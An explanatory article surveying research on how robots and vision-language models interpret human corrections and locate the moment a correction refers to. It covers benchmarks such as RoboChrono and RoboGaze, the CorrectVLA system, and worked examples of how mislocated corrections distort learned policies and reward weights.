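Before training, the smaller models often did worse with a correction than without one. On the full test set, LLaVA fell from 24% to 13% and Idefics2 from 18% to 0%, against 10% for random choice. After training on plain instructions, they scored only 18% and 21% on corrections, so they needed examples of corrections to learn from.

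Those examples contain a trap. A language model learns by predicting the text of its training examples, and a number called the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. A repair dialogue includes the robot's first, mistaken answer. If the loss covers the entire dialogue, the model practises giving the wrong answer as well as the right one. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues compared three versions of the loss, using both instructions and corrections for training:

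| What the loss covers | Idefics2, right block after a correction | LLaVA, right block after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| The entire dialogue | 26% | 44% |
| The person's words and the final answer | 32% | 37% |
| The final answer only | 47% | 54% |

Using only the final answer worked best for both models. The middle version also leaves out the mistaken answer, but it helped Idefics2 only a little and made LLaVA worse, so the mistaken answers can't be the full explanation. Using only the final answer brought no clear benefit for corrections about places.

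The models didn't fail on the same dialogues as people. When both human participants had found the right block, the best model found it only 45% of the time. When neither had, the models still found it in 16% to 25% of cases. In 50 dialogues examined more closely, the models usually interpreted "left" and "above" correctly but had trouble with rows and columns. Idefics2 also tended to overcorrect, going all the way to the right-hand side when told "right".

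### Do newer models do better?

The scores above are out of date, since they come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published BlockWorld-Repairs results for 2026 models, but there are later tests of related skills.

*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how well a model picks out what its partner describes. GPT-5.5, which is no longer the newest model, scored 25 percentage points below people under one set of rules for the conversation and 37 points below them under another. It changed its own choice in only 17 cases, and in about half of these the change introduced an error or replaced one wrong answer with another. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reports that vision-language models can confirm and repair references when prompted to, but don't adapt this to what their partner needs.

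A rejection that names no alternative also tests how readily a model changes its answer. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five LLMs maths problems and then questioned their answers, for instance with "Are you sure?". On solvable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 70% of its wrong answers and more than 99% of its right ones. A smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers but kept only 57% to 69% of its right ones. "Not that one" is a firmer objection than "Are you sure?", and these conversations involved no images. Still, the choice of LLM could affect whether a robot abandons the mug it has chosen too easily or sticks with it too long.

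A robot can also fail after the LLM has understood the correction. In a simulated test in *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the user says "the milk, not the butter" after the robot has started. This correction names its target, so it is much easier to interpret than "not that one". Even so, two robot policies fetched the right item in only 71% and 47% of runs when they switched to the new instruction midway. When the robot first reversed its movements with the gripper open, both policies succeeded every time. The researchers' explanation is that a policy can follow a new instruction only from the kinds of situation covered in its training, which rarely include a half-finished job.

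*Imagining Recovery* (2026) describes the same problem. When the instruction changed partway through a movement, policies often continued with the object they were already handling. Three policies succeeded in 18.3% to 35.5% of simulated runs on average. Success rose to between 82.6% and 92.7% with a method that first brings the robot to a state from which the policy can continue. So if a robot carries on with the red mug after being told "not that one", the LLM may still have interpreted the remark correctly.

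### What "no" rejects

A correction usually changes one part of what the robot was doing and leaves the rest unchanged. *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (2022) gives the example of a robot that hears "grasp the cube" and takes a red one. If the person then says "actually, the green", the robot should still grasp a cube, not a green block of another shape. "Not that one" also leaves the rest of the instruction unchanged, but it rules out the old object without specifying a new one.

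A correction can also be about the manner of an action. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) discusses a robot that has to wipe almonds off a table gently and slowly, but marker ink quickly and firmly. Suppose it wipes the almonds fast and hard, and the teacher says "no, wipe almonds gently and slowly". On its own, "no" could mean that the robot shouldn't have wiped anything. But the rest of the sentence tells it to wipe almonds, so the teacher must be rejecting only the manner.

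Appelgren and Lascarides base this on coherence, the idea that each remark in a conversation has to connect sensibly with what came before. A correction has to concern the action just done and deny some aspect of it. From that one sentence, a robot that knows neither "almonds" nor "gently" can infer quite a lot:

- The stuff it has just wiped was almonds.
- Its wiping wasn't gentle, wasn't slow, or was neither.
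- It should wipe almonds gently and slowly in future.

The shorter "no, do it quickly" leaves out what made speed necessary. To study this, the researchers replaced substances with coloured shapes. If the robot has just dealt with a red square, the rule could be that red things, squares or only red squares need quick handling. The learning program keeps all three rules and gives each a degree of belief,

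belief = α / (α + β),

where α counts the evidence for the rule and β the evidence against it. Suppose every rule starts with α = β = 1. The correction adds 1 to each α and raises each belief from 0.5 to 0.67. Later, the robot handles a red circle slowly, and the teacher says "yes". That adds 1 to the β of "red things need quick handling", which drops back to 0.5, while the other two rules stay at 0.67. If the program isn't sure that the shape was red, it adds a correspondingly smaller amount.

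The program has to learn the vocabulary at the same time. It treats "gently" as a range of values on a scale of force and uses both kinds of feedback to learn where that range lies. "No, gently" gives it an example of what isn't gentle, and "yes" gives it an example of what is, if it is already fairly confident that the situation called for gentleness. A network of probabilities called a Bayes net combines the rules and the word meanings, and it grows whenever the teacher uses a new word.

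In the experiments, a simulated teacher watched the program deal with 100 situations in each of five trials. The table shows the program's average number of mistakes and the standard deviation.

| What the program learned from | Teacher always gives the full rule | Teacher gives half the rules only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 16 ± 11 | 31 ± 18 |
| Only "yes" and "no" | 10 ± 5 | 16 ± 8 |
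| Everything except "yes" | 7 ± 3 | 13 ± 6 |
| Everything except examples of the wrong manner | 10 ± 7 | 22 ± 13 |
| Everything | 5 ± 2 | 11 ± 4 |

Using the words after "no" halved the program's mistakes when the teacher gave full rules and cut them by about a third when some rules were partial. Without examples of actions that were *not* gentle, the program did worse with partial corrections than one that understood only "yes" and "no".

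If "too fast there" works the same way, the speaker is rejecting the speed and accepting the mug, the grasp and the destination. But Appelgren and Lascarides built the coherence rules into their program by hand, and their teacher always tells the truth, uses one of three sentence patterns and comments on the latest action. In the mug run, the latest action at 8.2 s was slow carrying, so a robot that assumed the remark was about the latest action would conclude that 0.15 metres per second is too fast. An LLM could handle more varied wording, but it would still have to identify which action the remark was about.

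### Filling in a missing object from the motion

The path of the robot's arm may help identify an object that nobody named. In *Masked IRL*, a person shows the robot how to carry a mug and adds a comment such as "stay away". An LLM (GPT-5) receives the comment, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and has to explain the difference between the two paths. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table, the LLM completes the comment as "stay away from the table".

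The prompt limits how freely the LLM can interpret a comment. The LLM must keep the person's exact words, can use each object in only one completed command, and should judge how far away bulky things, such as people, are by horizontal distance. It can return more than one command if the path avoids several things, but it seldom did, averaging 1.12 commands per comment.

The researchers tested this in simulation with six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Each comment left out either the object ("stay close") or the relation ("table"). The LLM's answers included the right command 76.4% of the time. A random guess would be right about a third of the time for a missing object and half the time for a missing relation, so the comparison of paths gave the LLM useful information.

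Another LLM, GPT-4o, then marked which of the 19 numbers that describe each moment mattered to the command. With the original vague comments, it found 91% of the relevant numbers, but only 53% of the numbers it marked were relevant. It seems to have marked extra numbers to avoid missing relevant ones. With the completed commands, it found 88% of the relevant numbers, and 71% of those it marked were relevant. The F1 score, which combines the two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.670 to 0.783, compared with 0.882 for commands that were clear from the start.

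Finally, the researchers checked how often the robot's learned preferences picked the better of two paths. On new preferences, the full method did 21.4% better than a baseline trained on the vague comments. That figure overstates the benefit of completing the comments, because the full method also trained on the marked numbers and the baseline didn't. They also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of completed comments, which a robot in a home couldn't identify.

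Comparing paths is harder with corrections than with demonstrations. A detour in a demonstration shows what the person cares about because they chose the path, but the robot chose the path in the mug run, so a detour there shows only how its planner works.

Comparing each part of the carry with the mug's overall average speed of 0.20 metres per second could still help. Only the pass beside the glass is faster than average, so it is the obvious candidate for "too fast there". But this comparison finds what was unusual about the motion, and a person can also object to something the robot does every time.

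### When only earlier events identify the object

Sometimes a listener can't identify the object from the words and the present scene alone. If the robot has just brushed one of two identical mugs, a listener must remember which one to understand "not the one you touched."

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded in Time*, built a benchmark of such cases for robots with two arms. It has 18 tasks from laboratories, homes and factories, with instructions such as "Pick up the beaker that was stirred second". Each of its 4,680 recorded episodes combines a video of earlier events with an instruction and the movements that carry it out. (They call this "temporal grounding", although the robot has to find an object and not a segment.)

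Some episodes come in pairs with the same instruction and the same scene at the start of the task, but different earlier events that change the correct action. For example, the robot should take the left beaker in one episode and the right beaker in the other. A policy that ignores the earlier events can't distinguish the two episodes, so it can't reliably act correctly in both. Such pairs would also make a good test for the correction "not that one", with the same words and the same final image after two different runs.

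Wang and colleagues trained three policies on nine simulated tasks and ran each policy 540 times. The best two, HAMLET and π₀.₅, each succeeded 12 times overall (2.22%), even though HAMLET has a memory for earlier images and π₀.₅ does not.

The scores are too low for bad memory to explain. Most runs seem to have failed at basic handling, whether or not the policy had identified the right object. A policy that handled objects well and guessed which one to take should succeed far more often than 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues also scored the intermediate stages, such as touching, grasping and moving an object, and no policy averaged more than 5.4% there.

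On a real robot, π₀.₅ succeeded in zero to four of ten attempts at each of six tasks. It had no access to the earlier events, so its correct choices must have come from luck or from clues in the scene. VLA policies misread even phrases such as "the middle bowl", where everything they need is in view.

When an LLM interprets the correction, the policy may not need to remember earlier events. If the robot keeps a written record with an entry such as "gripper touched blue mug, 3.0 s", the LLM can look up which mug the robot touched and pass its current position to the policy. The record would need to track each mug as it moves, since two identical mugs could swap places after the contact. Wang and colleagues didn't test an LLM with such a record.

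## How well do current models find the moment, compared with the person watching?

A written record of the run helps an LLM only if the record includes the event the person meant. Otherwise, a vision-language model (VLM) has to find the moment in the video. Researchers have begun to measure how well VLMs do this, though mostly with easier questions than "when was it too fast?".

### What counts as finding the moment

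In most tests, the model gives a start and an end time, and researchers compare them with times a person marked. Many researchers count a guess as correct if its temporal overlap (tIoU) with the marked segment is at least 0.5. The share of questions with a correct guess is called recall at 0.5.

How much error this allows depends on the length of the target. If a guess has the right length d but is x seconds late, the two segments share d − x seconds and together cover d + x seconds. The guess therefore passes if

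(d − x) / (d + x) ≥ 0.5, which means x ≤ d/3.

A guess that contains the whole target passes if it is no more than twice as long.

| Target | Length | Largest shift that still passes | Longest guess that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole carry in the mug run | 5 s | 1.67 s | 10 s |
| The fast pass beside the glass | 1 s | 0.33 s | 2 s |
| A short correction | 0.5 s | 0.17 s | 1 s |
| A very short correction | 0.2 s | 0.07 s | 0.4 s |

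Suppose a model is always half a second late. Its overlap would be 0.82 on the carry, 0.33 on the fast pass and zero on the two short corrections. It could score well on a benchmark of long actions and still be useless for corrections.

An error of half a second rarely matters when labelling video. If an engineer wants examples of carrying, including a bit of the grasp at the start does little harm. For a correction, a guess can overlap enough to count as correct and still be poor. If a model answered "5.5 to 7.5 s" for the fast pass, its overlap would be exactly 0.5, but half of the rows it picked would show the mug moving slowly.

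### Finding an action by its name

The largest recent test comes from Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboChrono*. They collected 1,816 videos, about 25 hours in total, from 39 scenarios such as stacking, packing and cleaning. People steered robots by remote control in 34 scenarios and did the task with their bare hands in the other five. Annotators marked when each action started and ended.

To test localisation, the researchers gave 18 models, without extra training, a video, its length and the name of an action, and asked when the action started and ended, in seconds. If the action happened more than once, the question specified which occurrence. The table shows some of the results, with two other tests for comparison. In one, the model put frames in the right order, and in the other it picked the frame that matched a description or image.

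| Model | Locates the named action | Orders frames | Matches a frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.1% | 68.3% | 98.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 57.7% | 35.9% | 92.1% |
| RynnBrain1.1-122B | 51.2% | 32.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.9% | 32.9% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.7% | 49.6% | 24.5% |
| Guessing | not given | 25% | 25% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best at all three. Its matching was almost perfect, but it got nearly a third of the ordering questions wrong. Every model except GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored between 20% and 36% on ordering, which is close to guessing. Order matters for corrections such as "before you let go" or "the second time you tried", where the model may recognise both moments and still confuse them.

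The researchers also changed the input to see what the models relied on, using five models with downloadable weights and a smaller set of questions. These models located 30.4% of the actions with normal videos, 12.1% with the frames shuffled, and 7.6% with no images. So the models use the sequence of frames to find an action, but the drop doesn't show that they use it well, because even a perfect observer would fail with shuffled frames. Shuffling reduced their accuracy at naming the current action by less, from 62.6% to 53.6%.

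Some of the low localisation scores are due mainly to the units of the answers. The prompt asked for seconds, but some models answered with fractions of the video's length. For an action from 20 to 25 s in a 50-second video, such a model would answer "0.4 to 0.5" and get no credit, even though the segment was correct. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate a score that leaves these answers out. Converting the units could fix the problem. Other errors were real mistakes about time, such as segments that were far too long, missed the action or lay beyond the end of the video. Gemini 3.6 Flash's score is hard to interpret because the model also did no better than guessing at matching frames, which suggests a more general problem with how it handled the test.

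GPT-6 Astra's 72.1% probably overstates how well it would handle "too fast there". The question names the action, whereas the person in the mug run names only a quality of the motion. All the recorded runs also succeeded, so no model had to find a fault. The benchmark can't show how far behind a person GPT-6 Astra is, because the researchers didn't test people on the same questions.

### Short actions and exact boundaries

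Macrodata Labs built a smaller benchmark, *WGO Bench* (for "What's Going On"), from 75 robot videos and 25 first-person videos. Annotators divided the videos into 743 segments, and a model has to find the same divisions. *RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's results showed timing to be a major bottleneck and that models were especially likely to miss brief actions.

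*WGO Bench* does not test for anything as fine as the fast pass. Its annotators started a new segment when something visibly changed, such as when a hand picked up or opened an object, and ignored small adjustments of pose. By that rule, the whole carry in the mug run would be one segment, so a model could get a perfect score without noticing that the mug sped up.

Wei and colleagues tested several models on the robot videos from this benchmark and on 500 runs of their own. They required an overlap of 0.7 and used an F1 score from 0 to 100, which falls both when a model misses segments and when it invents them. The best general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 31.3 on the *WGO Bench* videos and 28.0 on the new runs. It scored 63.4 on the new runs on a separate scale that checks only whether the steps are right and in order, so it often identified the steps correctly but got their timing wrong.

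Training for this task helped. Wei and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on robot videos with marked actions, and it scored 49.2 on the *WGO Bench* videos.

The four general models also divided runs with one to four actions into about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many segments as the annotators did, but divided runs with nine or more actions into only about half to two thirds as many. The longer runs contained more actions that lasted under two seconds, and the models received only two frames per second.

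That frame rate is far too low for some corrections. With frames half a second apart, an event that lasts 0.2 s falls between two frames 60% of the time, in which case no model can see it. A spoken correction could help, because the system can send many more frames from the few seconds before speech onset and fewer from the rest of the run. Forty frames would cover four seconds at ten frames per second, and each row of the mug run would have its own image.

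The format of the images may matter too. In Scale AI's *Path to large scale dense video captioning*, models described steps in a video better when given collages, a sequence of frames and close-ups of the hands than when given the video itself. The best format scored 61.0% and plain video 28.7%. These scores measure the quality of descriptions, though, so the effect on timing could be smaller.

A model can also achieve decent overlap while placing the boundaries badly. In *YUBI-STAG*, Tateno, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM a list of the steps in a two-handed task, along with information about when each gripper was touching something, and asked when each step took place. They measured overlap and, separately, how well the model placed the boundaries between steps to within half a second.

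| Model | Overlap of segments | Boundaries within 0.5 s (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| The same model after training | 83.9 | 82.7 |

The untrained model's average overlap was high enough to pass a threshold of 0.5, but the model missed most of the boundaries. Training it on 29.4 hours of annotated video from other tasks nearly closed the gap between its overlap and boundary scores. A moderately sized model of this kind can therefore learn to place boundaries in tasks it hasn't seen.

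The robot's own measurements can be better evidence than video. Wei and colleagues' PhysExtend method uses no images. Given one run that a person has labelled, it looks for the same steps in another run of the same task. It chooses step boundaries so that the arm's position and progress fit the labelled run, each step lasts about as long as it did in that run, and the gripper opens or closes where it should. On runs of 100 tasks, it scored 71.0 for finding the right steps with an overlap of at least 0.7, while the best of four VLMs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 39.7. PhysExtend fails if the robot does the steps in a different order, so it can't replace a VLM in general. But for "too fast there", the robot's trajectory already contains the speed, which is better data than a model's estimate from video.

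### Finding something that went wrong

*RoboGaze* (2026) is closer to the problem of corrections, because models have to find faults that nobody has named. The researchers collected 914 AI-generated videos of robots at work, and annotators marked the start and end time of every visible failure. In one example, the robot's hand passes through a cup from 2.4 to 3.1 s.

Three senior annotators independently marked 180 of the videos, and the researchers measured how well they agreed. The table compares that agreement with the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eight VLMs tested.

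| | Identifies the failures (F1) | Overlap in time for failures it found | Correctly reports no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with a step-by-step prompt | 30.2 | 0.41 | 19% |
| Gemini with the RoboGaze system | 66.4 | 0.63 | 91% |
| Annotators compared with each other | 74.6 | 0.69 | 93% |

The RoboGaze system uses the model without further training. It splits the video into four-second windows, has the model describe each one, and groups the windows by subtask. For each subtask, it runs up to three prompts that each look for one kind of failure, such as a physically impossible movement. A "critic" prompt then checks each suspected failure and rejects those the images don't support.

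With the full system, Gemini came close to human agreement about when a failure happened. The human overlap was 0.69, compared with 0.63 for the system and 0.41 for the simple prompt. For two one-second segments, these overlaps correspond to offsets of about 0.18 s, 0.23 s and 0.42 s, but this is only a rough guide because the real failures varied in length. The overlap also leaves out failures that the model missed. On a score that counts both the description and the timing, the annotators reached 52.2, the system 42.4 and the simple prompt 12.9.

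These figures also show that even trained annotators with a recording didn't agree exactly on when a failure began and ended, so a model can't match everyone's idea of "there" to a tenth of a second.

With the simple prompt, Gemini reported a failure in four out of five videos that had none, as the last column of the table shows. The critic prevents this. In a version that used a smaller model, Gemma4-31B, removing the critic reduced the share of faultless videos recognised as such from 86% to 21%. But the system found slightly more of the severe failures without the critic, 94% instead of 91%, because the critic sometimes rejects real ones.

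When a person says "too fast there", the correction itself shows that something bothered them, so the model doesn't have to determine whether there was a fault. Its tendency to report faults that didn't happen would still cause trouble, because each false one adds another candidate for "there". A model with a strict standard for what counts as a fault could make the opposite mistake and rule out the fast movement because nothing broke or spilled.

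It's also unclear how well the results carry over to real robots. A hand passing through a cup, which can only happen in a generated video, may be easier to notice than a grasp that is slightly too high. In the long videos, sixteen evenly spaced frames completely missed 68% of the marked failures, so the system works through one window at a time.

Developers already use VLMs to find when events happen in robot videos. Google's documentation page *Video understanding* shows how to prompt the Gemini Robotics-ER 2 preview model for the second at which a robot completed a task. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) uses a VLM to find the earliest moment of a failure. Its prompt defines a failure as a grasp or placement that doesn't go as intended, or a movement of an object that ruins the plan, so the fast pass beside the glass doesn't count as one.

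Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such times to train a robot policy in *WorldGuide*. They ask Qwen3.5-VL-27B when each failure began, to a tenth of a second, and tell it to give its best estimate if it isn't sure. They checked a random sample of these times by hand. For each stretch of a successful run, their method looks for the most similar stretch among failed runs of the same task in which the failure began at about the same time. In one of their simulated test environments, the times have to match to within four frames, or about 0.2 s, so an estimate half a second off would pair the wrong moments.

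### CorrectVLA: the person supplies the moment

Kwon and colleagues avoid this problem by having the person state the time. Their system, CorrectVLA, is designed for a frozen VLA policy, meaning one that no longer learns. A person watches a recording of a failed run once and writes a correction such as "forward a little, down a little, 2.6–2.8 s". The system adds a short push to the policy's movements during that window and then lets the policy finish the task.

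GPT-5 mini converts each part of the sentence into the four entries (axis, direction, size and time window), with a choice of three words for the size. "Slightly" stands for 30% to 50% of the largest step the robot's controller allows, "more" for 50% to 80% and "much" for 80% to 100%. GPT-5 mini picks a value w within the range. If the policy's own action at time t is aₜ, the robot carries out

aₜ + δₜ, with δₜ = Σ wₖ φₖ(t),

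where the sum covers all the parts of the sentence that concern the same axis. The function φₖ rises from 0 at the start of window k to 1 and falls back to 0 at its end, so the push fades in and out. Most sentences had one or two parts, and none had more than five.

A push may need to come before the trouble is visible. In one simulated task, the robot has to put a black bowl in the top drawer but gets stuck at the drawer until the time limit of 13.3 s. The correction that worked was "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s", in the first half second of the run. A VLM that correctly reported when the robot got stuck would probably have given a later time, and a push then might have achieved nothing. CorrectVLA therefore needs the time when a change would help, which is harder to identify than the time when something went wrong.

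### Which failures a push can fix

To find out where such a push could work, Kwon and colleagues took the instructions each policy failed in their 90 simulated tasks and sorted them into four types. The first two are misread descriptions and wrong objects.

| Type of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | For "the back bowl", takes the bowl on the left | 47% | 50% |
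| Perception failure | Takes a can instead of the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object but grasps a few centimetres too high | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Does the first part of the task and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

The policy has the right object and the right plan only in execution misalignment, so the researchers wrote corrections only for that type. "Too fast there" would also fit this type if the person objects only to how the robot moves. "Not that one" belongs to one of the first two types, where even a well-timed push can't help.

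The push worked well where the researchers expected it to:

| Test | Success without correction | Success with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, tasks the policy was trained on | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Simulation, new tasks | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| Real arm, familiar object, two conditions | 10 of 30 in each | 30 of 30 in each |
| Real arm, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Real arm, folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
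| Real arm, stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

In the simulated tasks from its training, π₀.₅ failed 139 times, and 65 of those runs succeeded when repeated with a correction. On the new tasks, corrections rescued only 33 of 328 failures, because most were of types that a push can't fix. Execution misalignment accounted for 64 of the 328, and corrections rescued about half of those.

The real arm was an xArm7. Its policy had succeeded in 95% of pick-and-place attempts until the researchers moved the robot's base. After that, the policy kept missing the object in much the same way. The researchers took 40 to 80 seconds to write each correction, which was used for ten attempts. Folding and stacking failed because the policy never got beyond the first step.

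Reusing a correction works only if the fault recurs at about the same time. In simulation, the method fixed nine of ten failures on the black-bowl task, where the robot failed the same way each time. It did worst on closing the top drawer, where every failure was different.

### When a good correction breaks a good run

In the simulated results, the system applied the correction only to runs that had already failed, but that outcome isn't known when a robot starts a task. For one task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, Kwon and colleagues replayed the correction for 2.6 to 2.8 s on all 50 runs, whether or not they had originally failed. It rescued five of the nine failures but spoiled eight of the 41 successes, so successes fell from 41 to 38.

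The researchers express the net effect as

Δ = pρ − (1 − p)β,

where p is the share of runs that fail without the correction, ρ is the chance that the correction rescues a failure, and β is the chance that it spoils a success. For the microwave task, p = 0.18, ρ = 0.56 and β = 0.20, so Δ = −0.06. With the same ρ and β, the correction would start to pay off only if the policy failed in more than about 26% of runs. This explains why corrections did so well on the real arm. Most of the runs there were failing, so there was little to spoil.

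A person who watches one failed run can't estimate β, even if they find the right moment in that run, because they haven't seen the runs that go well.

### Do people know the timing better than the model?

Kwon and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini write corrections itself. It received the same videos of failed runs, had to produce the same four entries, and could refine its answer up to ten times. Its corrections rescued none of the 139 failures on familiar tasks and none of the 328 on new ones. The researchers conclude that the person is useful because they have a calibrated sense of how large the error was and when it happened.

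The comparison rules out the output format as the cause of GPT-5 mini's failure. The model also converted the people's sentences into numbers, and it succeeded when a person supplied the content but failed when it had to find the content in the video. The experiment shows much less about people and models in general.

GPT-5 mini's score of zero on CorrectVLA's task is weak evidence that a carefully prompted GPT-6 Astra would fail too, although it might. GPT-5 mini is a small model, and the researchers gave it a simple prompt. Model size and prompting can both make a large difference. In *RoboGaze*, a better procedure raised the same Gemini model's overlap from 0.41 to 0.63. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra located 72.1% of named actions, while several small models located fewer than a quarter.

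Kwon and colleagues doubt that a stronger model would be enough. They cite early tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and often understood the task but misjudged how high to lift, what angle to approach from or when to correct itself. These tests are a fair reason for caution, but steering a robot live is different from watching a finished recording and naming a time.

The researchers wrote all the corrections in the comparison themselves, and they knew what the three size words would make the robot do. An ordinary user at home who says "a bit lower" doesn't know how far the controller will move the arm. The researchers could also revise a correction if the robot still failed, although the first attempt was enough for most tasks.

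A score of zero also can't show whether GPT-5 mini picked the wrong moment, size, axis or direction, any one of which could ruin the correction. Size may be the least likely cause, because the person supplied only one of three words and GPT-5 mini chose the exact value in both cases, though this is a guess. To separate the causes, the researchers could have given GPT-5 mini the person's time window and let it choose the rest, then given it the rest and let it choose the window. They could also have moved the person's window by a fraction of a second to see how much the timing mattered. They acknowledge that they didn't try different windows.

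The complete lack of rescues is a little odd. A repeated run starts from the same position but with fresh random noise, so a policy that usually succeeds should sometimes recover by luck, even with a useless correction. Perhaps those runs started from positions so difficult that the policy almost always failed, or perhaps GPT-5 mini's pushes did harm, as the person's own push did to eight good runs in the microwave task. Repeating the failed runs without any correction would have distinguished these explanations. The researchers didn't do this, so some of the person's 65 rescues could also have been luck.

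The most important difference from a live remark such as "too fast there" is that the people in this experiment watched a recording and stated the time explicitly. Their sentences show that a person can identify a useful window afterwards, but not that a listener could work it out from "there" and the time of speaking. A more direct test would use the same failed runs, but have someone watching live say "there" instead of "2.6–2.8 s". The model would receive the remark, the time speech began, the trajectory and the video, and the researchers could count how many failures were fixed using the window it chose.

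## What does the robot learn wrongly when a correction is tied to the wrong thing?

CorrectVLA replays a correction without learning from it, so a badly chosen window can spoil some good runs, but the user can simply delete it. A robot that learns from corrections keeps the mistake, either in its policy or in its estimate of what the person wants. What it does next depends on which part of the interpretation was wrong:

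| Error | What the system concludes | What the robot does in later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong segment | "Too fast there" meant the approach to the tray | Creeps up to the tray and still rushes past the glass |
| Wrong aspect | The mug was too close to the glass | Takes a detour around the glass at full speed |
| Wrong object | "Not that one" meant the blue mug it brushed | Avoids the blue mug and keeps taking the red one |
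| Scope too wide | The robot should carry everything slowly | Takes twice as long over every carry |
| Scope too narrow | The robot should slow down beside this glass only | Rushes past the next glass, or a vase |

The experiments below used button presses, pushes, takeovers and typed corrections. None tested what happens when a spoken correction is deliberately tied to the wrong segment or the object it names is swapped. The effects described for the mug run are therefore calculated from published learning rules, and nobody has measured them on a robot.

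### Relabelling the wrong two seconds

Suppose a system counts back two seconds from speech onset, much as OLAF does from the stop button, and halves the robot's speed in every row of that window. For "too fast there", the window from 6.2 to 8.2 s again contains eight fast rows and twelve slow ones, so 60% of the changed rows needed no change. The window also misses the first two rows (0.2 s) of the fast pass, which stay in the training data as examples of good behaviour.

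The effect on the robot depends on how it learns. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, describe a system called CEILing that trains a policy π by minimising

L(s, a) = −q log π(a | s)

over all recorded pairs of state s and action a. The label q is 1 for an ordinary good step, 0 for a step that the system should ignore, and higher for steps that a person corrected. CEILing's policy gives a bell curve of fixed width over possible actions, so minimising L amounts to minimising the squared error, weighted by q. If the network can't distinguish two situations, it learns the weighted average of their actions.

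If the network treated the whole pass beside the glass as one situation, and everything from there to the end of the carry as another, it would learn the speeds in the table.

| Training data | Speed beside the glass | Speed from the glass to the tray |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.40 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| The relabelled run alone | 0.24 m/s | 0.105 m/s |
| The relabelled run and nine identical uncorrected runs | 0.38 m/s | 0.146 m/s |
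| The same ten runs, with extra weight on relabelled rows | 0.23 m/s | 0.091 m/s |
| What the person wanted | 0.20 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

With ten runs and equal weights, the correction hardly changes anything. CEILing avoids this by multiplying the weight of each corrected step by the ratio of uncorrected to corrected steps, which here is 1,180 to 20, or 59. The extra weight makes the robot slow down beside the glass, but it also strengthens the twelve wrong labels, so the robot approaches the tray about 40% more slowly than before, although nobody had complained about its speed there.

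A network that could tell the first 0.2 s of the pass from the rest would instead learn to move the mug at 0.40 metres per second for the first 8 cm and then brake to 0.20, which might spill the drink.

Ignoring the window instead of relabelling it would avoid the slow approach but wouldn't fix the fault. With q set to 0 from 6.2 to 8.2 s, the only remaining examples of the pass would be the two rows the window missed, both at 0.40 metres per second.

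Chisari and colleagues saw signs of this problem when twelve people trained a simulated arm on four tasks. In one condition, people could only mark stretches of motion as good or bad with a button, and the policy learned from the good ones. It succeeded in 81%, 41%, 42% and 32% of attempts on the four tasks. With the full system, which also let people steer the arm, the policy succeeded in 90% to 94% of attempts. The researchers partly blame small errors in the timing of button presses, which left bad actions among the good examples. But people in the button-only condition also couldn't show the robot a better movement, so we can't tell from the gap how much harm the timing errors did.

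### Changing the wrong weight

Other systems learn a reward, a score for how much the person would like a trajectory. In the simplest version, the reward is **w** · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the features of trajectory ξ and **w** holds a weight for each. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) derives an update for these weights by assuming that the corrected trajectory is better than the original. The robot looks for weights that separate the two rewards as much as possible without moving far from its current weights **w**ₒₗ𝒹, so it maximises

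**w** · (Φ(corrected) − Φ(original)) − ‖**w** − **w**ₒₗ𝒹‖² / 2α.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

**w** ← **w** + α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(original)).

This is the rule that Zhang and Dragan used for pushed waypoints, with the sign reversed because they worked with costs.

For the mug run, we use three features: the average speed beside the glass, during the rest of the carry, and while placing the mug. We average the speeds because adding them up row by row would hide the correction. At half the speed, the pass takes twenty rows instead of ten, so both sums are 4.0. All the weights start at 0, and α is 1.

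If the system finds the right segment, it compares a pass at 0.20 metres per second with the original at 0.40. The first feature changes by −0.20, so its weight becomes −0.20. The robot now loses reward for speed beside the glass, so it will slow down there. How much it slows depends on its other rewards, such as one for finishing quickly.

Now suppose the speech recogniser delivers the sentence at 9.5 s, and the system applies the correction to whatever the arm is doing at that moment. The arm is placing the mug at an average of, say, 0.10 metres per second. Halving that speed changes the third feature by −0.05, so the weight on placing speed becomes −0.05. The weight on speed beside the glass stays at 0, and in the next run the mug passes the glass at 0.40 metres per second again.

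The person will probably repeat the complaint. If the system makes the same error each time and the robot keeps each halved speed, placing takes 6 s after one correction, 12 s after two and 24 s after three, while the pass beside the glass stays the same.

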